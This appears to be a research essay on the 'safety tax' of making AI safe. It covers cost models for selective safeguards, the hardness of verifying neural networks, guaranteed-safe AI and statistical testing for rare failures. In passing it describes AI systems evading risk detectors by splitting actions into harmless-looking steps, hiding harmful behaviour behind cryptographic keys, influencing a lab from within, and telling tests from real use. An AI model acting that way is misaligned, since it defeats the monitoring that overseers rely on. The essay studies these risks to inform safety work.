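Using a single exponent assumes that the extra cost follows the same rule at every scale. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, drops this assumption and lets the extra cost of making a dangerous technology safe, or "safety tax", vary with how capable the technology is. Some problems need solving only once. For example, fire-resistant materials protect much larger buildings than the ones their inventors had in mind, and they cost little to use. Other problems, like computer security, need continuing work because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Most problems are a mixture. Error-correcting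 codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every message slightly longer. Even in computer security, individual flaws often have permanent fixes.

Cotton-Barratt measures both capability and safety by the resources invested in them, such as dollars or months of research. He plots the safety investment a technology needs against the capability investment, with each step along either axis representing a tenfold increase. Every constant tax is then a line at 45 degrees. A project that always spends 10 per cent as much on safety as on capability moves along one of these lines, and it stays safe as long as the technology's curve is below that line.

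The formula with one exponent gives a straight line of slope a on this chart. A real technology would have a curve, so its exponent would change as it developed, and the growth claim could be true for only part of that time.

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak partway through the development of most technologies. A technology with no power needs few precautions. Later, the technology is already dangerous while people are still working out how to make it safe, so the tax includes that research. At full maturity, nothing important is left to discover about capability or safety, and the tax settles at whatever is needed to apply the best known precautions. There could be several peaks, or none higher than the final level if the safety research happened to finish first.

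He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for people trying to coordinate, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. A requirement that never exceeded 0.1 per cent would be fairly easy to meet, but spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is also a problem because, if capability jumps, almost all further work may have to go into safety for a while.

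The spending needed for safety can rise even as the tax falls. If the required tax is 50 per cent when $10 billion has gone into capability, and 5 per cent when $1 trillion has, the total needed for safety has risen from $5 billion to $50 billion.

How much safety a technology needs also depends on how much risk people will accept, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with contours, one for each level of risk. He expects the contours to be close together where engineers understand a problem well and need only add backups, so reducing the risk further takes few extra resources. With AI, the contours may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A tax of 20 per cent might then make the risk very low or provide almost no protection, and developers might not be able to tell which, even after paying it.

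He acknowledges that the model simplifies. It adds together one-time research costs and costs that recur with each system. It also measures capability and safety each on a single scale, even though earlier safety work may lose its value when the way AI is built changes. And it leaves out time. Some safety work can't start until systems reach a certain capability, and more money won't make it start sooner.

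*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* applies a similar division to the safety research that AI systems might do themselves. Suppose each new generation needs alignment research that would cost 1 per cent of its development budget if unrestricted AI systems did the work. If researchers use safer systems with a tax of 1,000 per cent, the research costs 11 per cent of the budget, which a developer might well accept. But the taxes compound if the next generation's own tax is much higher. If a solution works at any scale, the research is needed only once, so the tax matters only if it makes that research cost more than people can raise in time.

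### Where AI's peak might be

*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) places the highest safety tax for AI in the period of mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems have passed people at research and strategic planning but not by an enormous margin. The tax here is the cost of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Lesser harms could call for expensive precautions much earlier.

He thinks the tax is low for systems about as capable as people because such systems have few ways to cause a catastrophe on that scale. They would struggle to build their own power base, and they could not easily hide the computing power needed for a rival AI laboratory. They might try to influence a leading laboratory from within, but the laboratory could look for this and would have more physical power, so the systems would need to know far more than its staff about what was going on.

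He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time of strong superintelligence. He thinks there are surely ways to build a mind that thinks usefully and safely. The first ones that people discover may need a lot of supervision, but later designs could be safe by construction and need little. Developers would already have had to learn how to align moderately superintelligent systems, and those systems might have worked out much of the theory. He concedes that a new kind of AI could make these practices obsolete, but he expects some general lessons to still apply.

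In the middle period, AI systems may automate capability research much faster than safety research, which would raise the tax. If a project needs $100 of capability work and $10 of safety work, the tax is 10 per cent. If automation then cuts the cost of capability work to a tenth but the cost of safety work only to a half, the project needs $10 and $5, and the tax rises to 50 per cent. If the rates were reversed, the tax would fall to 2 per cent.

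Cotton-Barratt argues that such imbalances are most likely in this period. Before it, automation proceeds at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. After it, AI systems could automate any field, and the balance would depend on how people divided computing power among them. He also gives two reasons to expect capability research to be ahead. It is easier to score and therefore to automate, and good safety work may need a kind of philosophical judgement that capability work doesn't.

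One reader doubted that even superintelligent systems would have this judgement by default, since language models had improved most in subjects with clear right answers. In reply, Cotton-Barratt limited his claim to questions that have a factual answer but cannot be tested directly, such as whether people would come to regret what a new AI does. Developers could train systems on similar questions whose answers they already know. This would help make later systems safer, but developers would have to trust that skill on the practice questions carries over to the ones they cannot test.

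He says he isn't very confident about any of this but would rather be wrong than vague. His explanation for the rise seems stronger than the one for the fall. More capable systems can do more damage, so they need more precautions. The fall requires researchers to find much more efficient ways to make AI safe, and to get through the most dangerous period first. If he is right about both, measurements on today's systems come from before the peak and could greatly underestimate it.

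### Costly safeguards for risky actions only

Developers don't have to treat everything a system does in the same way. If a fraction f of its actions needs safeguards that multiply their cost by m, and each action would otherwise cost the same, the cost relative to an unsafe system is

1 + f(m − 1)

Safeguards that make 1 per cent of actions 20 times as expensive add 19 per cent to the overall cost. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) gives the example of a hundredfold cost on one action in a thousand, which adds about 10 per cent. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* puts the tax at 40 per cent when a model has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the correct figure is 30 per cent, because those tasks would have needed one answer anyway.

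Gooen thinks competition makes expensive safeguards unaffordable mainly when developers apply them to every task. If most of the danger comes from fewer than 1 per cent of tasks, developers could use slow, thoroughly vetted systems only for those and still get much of the benefit. Research on systems that are ten or a hundred times as expensive would then be worthwhile, even though nobody would use them for everyday work.

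This requires someone to know which actions are risky. Gooen suggests that some cases are obvious, such as developing frontier models or changing a large company's main database, and that customers would pay 100 times as much to use a more reliable system for their most important work. One reader asked how the top few per cent of tasks were ranked, and pointed out that developers already run automatic checks on every prompt. Gooen replied that he meant the tasks where reliability matters most, and that existing checks mainly block requests that are obviously dangerous.

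False alarms can make it much more expensive to safeguard only the risky actions. In the example where 1 per cent of actions are risky and a safeguarded action costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, a detector that catches every risky action but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones applies safeguards to nearly 6 per cent of all actions. This raises the extra cost from 19 per cent to 113 per cent. The extra cost stays below 40 per cent only if the detector flags no more than about one harmless action in a hundred.

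If the detector cost as much as OpenAI's monitoring, it would add 20 percentage points to the extra cost in this example, raising it from 19 to 39 per cent. A much cheaper detector may be too simple to predict an action's consequences.

The actions that the detector misses limit the benefit. If it misses a tenth of the risk, even perfect safeguards on everything it flags can't reduce the total risk more than tenfold. Developers could make the detector more sensitive, but that would usually cause more false alarms. The misses are also unlikely to be random. A system trying to avoid scrutiny could split a risky action into harmless-looking steps, as people already do with forbidden requests.

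The arithmetic so far assumes that risky actions are not longer or more complicated than others. If each risky action takes ten times as much computing as an ordinary one before any safeguards, the 1 per cent of actions that are risky account for about 9 per cent of the computing, and safeguards that multiply their computing by 20 add 174 per cent to the total. This matters for one of Gooen's own examples, the development of frontier models, which takes a great deal of computing.

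Developers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what a system can do. Gooen compares this to a company that gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account and has everyone else send them requests. Most employees can't make payments at all, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous payment among millions of other actions. This works well when the danger depends on a resource developers can withhold, such as a password or a machine, but less well when it comes from ordinary products like advice or computer code, which people may later use somewhere important. Gooen accepts that risk could be spread too widely for his approach to work, but doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort.

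Applying safeguards only to risky actions lowers k but may leave a unchanged. The extra cost is f(m − 1)C, which grows in proportion to C if f and m stay fixed. The tax is then smaller than it would be with safeguards on every action, but it stays constant as systems improve. It falls only if risky actions become rarer or safeguards become cheaper relative to ordinary actions. However, f could easily rise with capability, because more of what a system does could cause serious harm. If an action with safeguards costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, the tax is 19 per cent when 1 per cent of actions are risky, 190 per cent when a tenth are, and 950 per cent when half are.

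## The cost of mathematical proof

With the most obvious way to verify a neural network, each extra unit doubles the time needed. Repeated doubling eventually overtakes any power of C, so no exponent a is large enough to describe this growth. Practical tools do much better, and designers can make a network easier to verify, so the time a proof takes depends heavily on the property and on the system.

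### What a verifier does

A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a range of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. It tries either to prove that the network's output meets the requirement for every input in the range or to find an input for which it doesn't. Most verification research concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear formula.

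Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

The output is y = a + b, and y must never exceed 1.5. Two units have four combinations of on and off.

| Unit a | Unit b | Inputs that produce this | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x above 0 | x, so at most 1 |
| Off | On | x below 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | 0 |
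| On | On | None | None |

The output stays below 1.5 in every case, which proves the property. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so n units have up to 2^n. That limit is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 units in each of the aircraft networks.

A quicker method is to track ranges. As x goes from −1 to 1, a and b each stay between 0 and 1, so y cannot exceed 2. This takes almost no work, but it doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.5, because the estimate is too high: it allows a and b to be large at the same time. The verifier can then split the problem by whether unit a is on. If a is on, b must be off, and y is at most 1. If a is off, y equals b, which is also at most 1. This requires two cases instead of four.

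Modern verifiers mostly work this way, splitting on a unit only when the ranges are too loose. Many units are always on or always off over the inputs in question, so the verifier never has to split on them. *Reluplex*, which extended a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, also put off splitting for as long as possible. It could ignore many units, which cut the search at least tenfold. Earlier specialised tools had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

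### Networks that are hard to verify

No known verifier is fast on every network, and the pair of units in the example helps explain why. If its input is the difference between two numbers, the pair calculates the distance between them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes how to express a well-known hard problem using such pairs. For example, a coach might want to split players into two teams with as many rivals as possible on opposite sides. The network for this problem has an input between 0 and 1 for each player and a pair of units for each rivalry, and its output is the sum of the distances between rivals' inputs.

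For any one player, setting the input to at least one of 0 and 1 gives an output as high as any value in between. The highest output therefore occurs when every player is at 0 or 1, which divides the players into two teams. That output equals the largest number of rivalries that any division can separate, which is 2 for three players who are all rivals. A verifier that could determine whether the output ever exceeds 40 could therefore also solve the coach's problem of whether any division separates more than 40 pairs of rivals. Fifty players can be divided in about 560 trillion ways, and nobody knows a method whose running time avoids exponential growth in every case.

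*Reluplex* concluded that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all of these quickly. Strictly, this result applies to finding a violation, which anyone can check by running the violating input through the network. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) classifies proving that no violation exists as coNP-hard, and such a proof may have to be extremely long.

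Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, worked out what drives the growth. For a network with d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units in each, the number of regions in which the network is a single linear formula is at most about

n^(hd)

An algorithm can verify the network by checking every region of inputs on which the network is linear. Researchers have proved that, under a widely used conjecture about how long logic problems take, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For a network with one hidden layer, ten times as many units could mean 100 times the work with two inputs and 100,000 times with five. If C is the computation needed to run such a network, the computation needed to verify it grows in the worst case as C^a, where a is roughly the number of inputs. If the number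 of inputs also grows, verification can grow faster than any fixed power of C.

This would strongly support the growth claim if real networks were like the worst case. For the aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the formula gives about 10^51 regions, but *Reluplex* still proved several of their properties.

Soltanalian shows that some networks remain hard to verify even after a little random noise is added to their weights, so the difficulty does not depend on exact values. Noise does make the worst cases easier for the simplex method, a standard tool for planning problems, which helps explain why it works well in practice. Soltanalian builds networks that encode logical formulas and adds random noise with a typical size of about 0.0005 to every weight. For a formula with m clauses, the chance that this changes whether the network is safe is at most e^(−m/8),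 or about one in 3,000 for 64 clauses. The total noise grows with the network, but so does the gap between the safe and unsafe cases. A verifier that was always fast on noisy networks could therefore solve problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution.

The networks in this proof were still built to be hard, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are like them. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they are.

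### Rice's theorem

Some properties of programs are impossible to verify in general, however much time is available. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which can be applied to safety. To find out whether any program M ever finishes on a certain input, someone could write a new program that simulates M on that input and then, if M finishes, does something forbidden. A checker that could always tell whether a program does the forbidden thing could therefore also tell whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this.

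A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem becomes relevant when an AI system can write and run programs of any length, unless developers limit the time and memory those programs can use. A checker can also answer "don't know" about some programs, which developers can then refuse to run.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But developers can construct endlessly many provably aligned systems, they add, by combining operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture rather than expect to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. They also want a guarantee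 that every system will stop.

Developers can have proofs if they restrict themselves to systems they can check. The safety tax then depends on how much more those systems cost to build and run than equally capable ones that nobody can check.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is much more pessimistic and claims to prove in five independent ways that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The argument about verification is the most relevant to the growth claim. Yao takes a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values. Checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so checking whether the system is perfectly safe is too. Yao assumes that more capable systems can represent formulas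 with more variables, and concludes that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with capability.

The proof is about a system that someone built to encode a hard formula. Greater capability lets people build such systems but doesn't force them to. A large computer can run programs that are impossible to analyse, but it can also run simple ones like a calculator. Yao's proposals include limiting systems to what people can verify and developing systems that are safe by construction, which is close to what Melo and colleagues recommend.

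Yao also says that the difficulty extends to systems that may fail once in a billion uses, provided they are sufficiently complex. The proof implies nearly the reverse, because it covers only failure rates below 2^(−m), where m is the number of variables. With 30 variables, that limit is already slightly less than one in a billion. With 29 or fewer, there are at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. With more variables, roughly three billion random trials without a failure would support the one-in-a-billion bound with 95 per cent confidence.

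Yao reasonably objects to random trials because a capable system with the wrong goals would look for rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so its average failure rate would be a poor measure of the danger. But this is a reason to consider the worst input to a given system, while the complexity result is about the worst system. An opponent can make a system harder to verify by helping to build it, not by choosing its inputs. For example, they could hide a harmful behaviour behind a cryptographic key, a construction Yao also uses. Such hidden behaviour is a serious concern if developers don't trust whoever trained a network, or if an AI system designs its own successor.

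In another of the five proofs, Yao concludes that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would never find one. A network with a single weight is a counterexample. If its output is wx for inputs x between 0 and 1, and safety requires that the output not exceed 1, then every w up to 1 is safe. Yao also assumes that a network's safety margin changes smoothly with its weights, but then claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can eliminate a comfortable margin, which contradicts the assumption. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random systems met the safety threshold, which is rare but well above zero.

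Another argument, based on counting possible behaviours, fails because training does not choose among them at random. Four yes-or-no inputs allow 65,536 different behaviours, and if only one of them is safe, random choice will almost never find it. By the same calculation, training would almost never produce a network that can add, since correct addition is also one behaviour among a huge number.

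Yao starts from a point that is harder to dismiss. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task, so they may not be able to write down all the rules for doing it safely either. The argument is convincing for a rule like "avoid harm", but a requirement can be much simpler than a method of meeting it, as with the 500-foot rule for aircraft.

### What verifiers can handle

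Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools run on equally priced cloud machines. Each set of problems had a total time limit of six hours. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

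The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Various research teams contributed problems like these, though the tools could run out of time on any of them:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The certificate is valid in every state within set limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advisories are appropriate over given ranges of positions and speeds |
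| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays correct when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays correct after small changes to one or more pixels |

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest network here. It is more than two million times the size of the larger of the two vision transformers, which are a more relevant comparison because language models are also transformers. Because transformers are so hard to verify, the team that contributed these two had made them unusually shallow and narrow and replaced a standard component.

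The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The image generators are large, but only five numbers can vary, each within a small range. Most of the properties for image classifiers concern tiny changes to a single picture, so a proof for one picture doesn't cover any other. The control certificates have to hold over all possible states, but those networks are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues also describe a program that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but can take much longer to verify. The program changes units that were always on or always off so that they switch within the range of inputs.

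These results do not provide an exponent for the growth claim, because the teams that contribute the problems choose different properties for different networks and often remove the easy problems. For the vision transformers, the team excluded images that a simple method could verify and most of those for which an attack had found a counterexample. Estimating the exponent would require verifying the same property, at the same strength, on networks of increasing size.

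One of the language problems is an example of what verifying part of a chatbot might involve. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all of their lists. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer for every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and nobody has proved that a new rewording will land in the box. Even so, such a network could screen requests before they reach a larger model.

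### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. In interval bound propagation, the training program carries a range of inputs through the network, as in the two-unit example, and penalises the network if the worst output in the resulting range would be wrong. The network learns weights for which these quick estimates are good enough. Adversarial training, which uses attacks to find bad inputs, also tends to make networks more robust, but it doesn't produce a proof.

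This may reduce accuracy, because the network has to give up distinctions that depend on small differences between inputs. The two vision transformers in the competition, which their designers trained for robustness, classify about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, while ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent correctly. But much of this gap could come from the transformers' small size. The more accurate transformer had a small amount of interval training and the other had none, but they also differ in depth and in the size of the changes used in training. A fair estimate of the loss of accuracy would require comparing networks of the same size and design, with and without such training.

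Another option is to choose an architecture that is easier to analyse. One set of problems uses two-level lattice networks, for which researchers have developed fast special-purpose algorithms. Some of these networks have 67 million parameters, but all have only two inputs. They show that parameter count alone doesn't make verification infeasible, though this may not extend to chatbots, which have far more inputs.

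### Guaranteed safe AI

If today's networks are too hard to verify, developers could try to prove properties of the systems around them. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building AI and the technology it depends on with mathematical proofs of important safety properties. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, with its specification, world model and verifier, is part of the same programme. Its supporters have in mind, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

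Critics doubt that such proofs can guarantee much about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain bugs, but it could not guarantee that the lander would land safely, or even that a transistor would not fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent. Developers of self-driving cars also verify some of their software, and have strong financial reasons to prove that the cars won't crash, but nobody has such a proof.

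Biology would be much harder to model. The critics argue that to prove a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

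Supporters reply that the synthesiser only has to refuse certain sequences, and proving that it does so requires a model of the machine, not of the human body. When people cite Turing's result that no general method can determine whether any given program will finish, Omohundro similarly replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design software for verification from the start. His main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, using software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets and unbreakable cryptography.

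The reply works for these properties, but it leaves many possible harms uncovered. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that nobody has thought of. Similarly, if a program sends requests to a database on somebody else's server, its designers may be able to prove that it always does what they intended. Proving that it never harms the server is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug there. The proof would need a full description of the server and of every other system that the program might affect.

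Omohundro acknowledges that an AI system could also avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own. The future he describes as safe requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the riskiest. His approach therefore requires replacing a great deal of existing hardware and software, and persuading or forcing everyone to use the replacement. Much of that work would not depend on how capable any particular AI system is, so it supports the level claim more than the growth claim.

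### When AI writes the proofs

The best reason to expect certification costs to fall is that finding a proof can be very hard while checking it is easy. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but almost none to check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Formal proofs have the same advantage. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it, a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system found the proof, or whether the author is trustworthy.

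Omohundro wants to use mathematical proof to get safe work out of untrusted AI systems. The AI produces a design or code, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A trusted checker examines the proof, and people use the design or code only if the proof passes. AI systems such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 were already writing Lean proofs in 2024. Omohundro reported that year that several specialists expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026.

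This challenges the premise that developers cannot get guarantees by using more computing power. If progress in AI reduces the work needed to prove code correct at least as fast as it increases the amount of code that needs proof, the safety tax on verified software will fall. Dividing software into modules can also keep the work of proof proportional to the software's size, because developers can prove each module separately and use those proofs to verify the whole.

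Neural network verification would benefit from some of the same discipline. In the 2025 competition, one tool gave 55 incorrect or unsupported answers under the stricter rules, another gave five and a third gave two. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the input through the network, although rounding differences made some violations appear on one kind of hardware and not on another. They have no equally simple way to confirm that a network is safe. In the long term, they want tools to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

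However, long proofs can take a long time to check. If a proof divides a network's behaviour into 2^50 cases, a checker that handles a million cases a second needs about 36 years. If a basic conjecture in complexity theory is true, as most complexity theorists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, so even a perfect AI mathematician could not find one. Researchers are trying to shorten proofs by first working out how a network reaches its answers, but this works only as far as they understand the network.

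An unsafe system also cannot be proved safe, so it must be repaired first. An AI that writes software can fix a bug and try the proof again, but it is much less clear how to repair a large trained network, since changing the weights to remove one violation may create another. AI-written proofs are therefore likely to help much more with the software that AI systems write and the software that confines them than with the networks themselves.

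Even for software, somebody has to decide what to prove. A specification for a sorting program might say that the output must be in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that. So the specification also has to say that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. An AI can suggest this addition, but if nobody trusts the AI, a person has to read the specification and judge whether anything else is missing.

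Writing and reviewing the specification could come to dominate the cost of certifying a program. Suppose this work accounts for 10 per cent of the cost, finding the proof for 89 per cent and checking the proof for 1 per cent. If AI makes finding proofs a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to about 12 per cent of what it was. The specification then makes up 84 per cent of that, and further improvements in finding proofs can save less than a tenth of the remaining cost.

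Some properties take more work to specify as AI becomes more capable, but others don't. The requirement that a chip never reveal its secret key is the same whether the attacker is a student or a superintelligence, although the world model may have to include more ways of attacking the chip. By contrast, a requirement that an AI's advice do no harm has to cover every subject the AI can advise on, so people would have to extend it as the AI learned to do more.

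The world model can become a bottleneck too. Engineers can describe the surroundings of software almost exactly if it interacts only with other known software, but researchers have to observe the effects of a new drug or an economic policy. AI could help design the experiments and analyse the results, but if a side effect takes two years to appear, a faster proof would not make the evidence available sooner.

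## The cost of ruling out rare and worst-case failures

Developers who cannot prove a system safe can run it many times and count its failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all n trials.

Suppose a system will take a billion actions, and its developer wants at most a 1 per cent chance that any of them fails. The chance of at least one failure in N actions is about Np when that product is small, so p can be at most one in 100 billion. Showing this takes 300 billion trials, or 300 times as many as the deployment itself. In general, if q is the acceptable chance of any failure, the developer needs

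n = 3N/q

If a trial costs as much as a deployed action, this is a safety tax of 30,000 per cent on running costs. The tax doesn't depend on N, because ten times as many actions need ten times as many trials. The arithmetic therefore supports the level claim but not the growth claim. The tax does grow if people accept less risk from more capable systems. If the deployment grows tenfold and q falls to a tenth of its value, the number of trials rises a hundredfold, which corresponds to an exponent a of 2.

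A system that only just meets the standard, with a failure rate of exactly one in 100 billion, would fail three times on average in 300 billion trials. It would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, which requires no failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system has to be nearly 60 times safer than the standard. Judging the results would take a person about 2.5 million working years at a minute per trial, so a program has to do it. If the program notices only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

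### Lessons from ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and trains. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

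Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

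AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so their main obstacle is the expense of testing rather than the time it takes. Some systems also need far fewer trials. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.1 million years is for software that receives ten inputs a second. If the software received one input a day, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test would take 1.3 years. Similarly, an AI system that makes one important decision a day is easier to test than one that acts constantly, provided that a simulation can reproduce the decision quickly and accurately. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually need more computing for each input, which removes much of the advantage.

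Fixing each failure and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

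Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because frequent faults show up early. The remaining faults are rare, so removing one improves the program only slightly. In the testing of a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.7-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time rose 11.7-fold. At that rate, each tenfold gain in reliability would take nearly 80 times as much testing. If systems that cost ten times as much must also be ten times as reliable, Cappelen and colleagues' perfection barrier raises the tax whenever a tenfold gain in reliability takes more than ten times as much testing. These figures therefore support the growth claim for systems made safe by testing and removing faults. They come from a single program, though Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw diminishing returns in their own work.

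A repair can also introduce a new fault, so after each repair a cautious engineer has to restart the count of trials without a failure. This is a serious problem for AI, because retraining a model changes many of its weights and could alter its behaviour on any input. A developer who releases a new version every few months may never run enough trials on any one version to rule out rare failures.

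Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as the evidence comes in. For someone who starts with no information, after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The chance of another clean period as long as the first is therefore only one half. If the same formula applies to actions, 99 billion clean trials would give a 99 per cent chance that the next billion actions would also be clean. The rule of three requires about three times as many trials, because it uses an upper limit on the failure rate, while the Bayesian calculation averages over possible rates. The formula also suggests a case for expanding a deployment gradually. After a billion clean actions, the next ten million have a 99 per cent chance of being clean, although the first billion would have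 had no such assurance.

Good reasons to expect high reliability reduce the number of trials needed, but they are rarely strong enough. Even if a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is only 11 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini also considered running several versions of a program, each written by a different team, and using the majority output. In experiments, this helped much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 nevertheless highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

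All these calculations assume that the trials resemble deployment. A program that is reliable for one user may be unreliable for another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a failure rate in one environment from a rate measured in another. For AI, a million rewordings of a thousand requests may provide little more evidence than the thousand requests themselves. Models that can tell a test from real use make the problem worse.

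### Forecasting failures from near misses

When a test produces no failures, the failure count leaves out how likely each request was to cause one. A request that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails once in a trillion will probably both look safe after a single attempt, but the first is much more worrying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use such differences in probability to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test.

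They measure each request's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's response to it will show some unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that, for large n,

log(1/Q(n)) = c·n^(−s)

where c and s are constants that they estimate from the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, gives reasons to expect this pattern for many kinds of data.

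For example, suppose the worst request in a hundred succeeds once in a million (10^6) attempts, and the worst in a thousand succeeds once in ten thousand (10^4). The exponent falls from six to four, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the worst request in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000, even though the test could easily have contained no failures.

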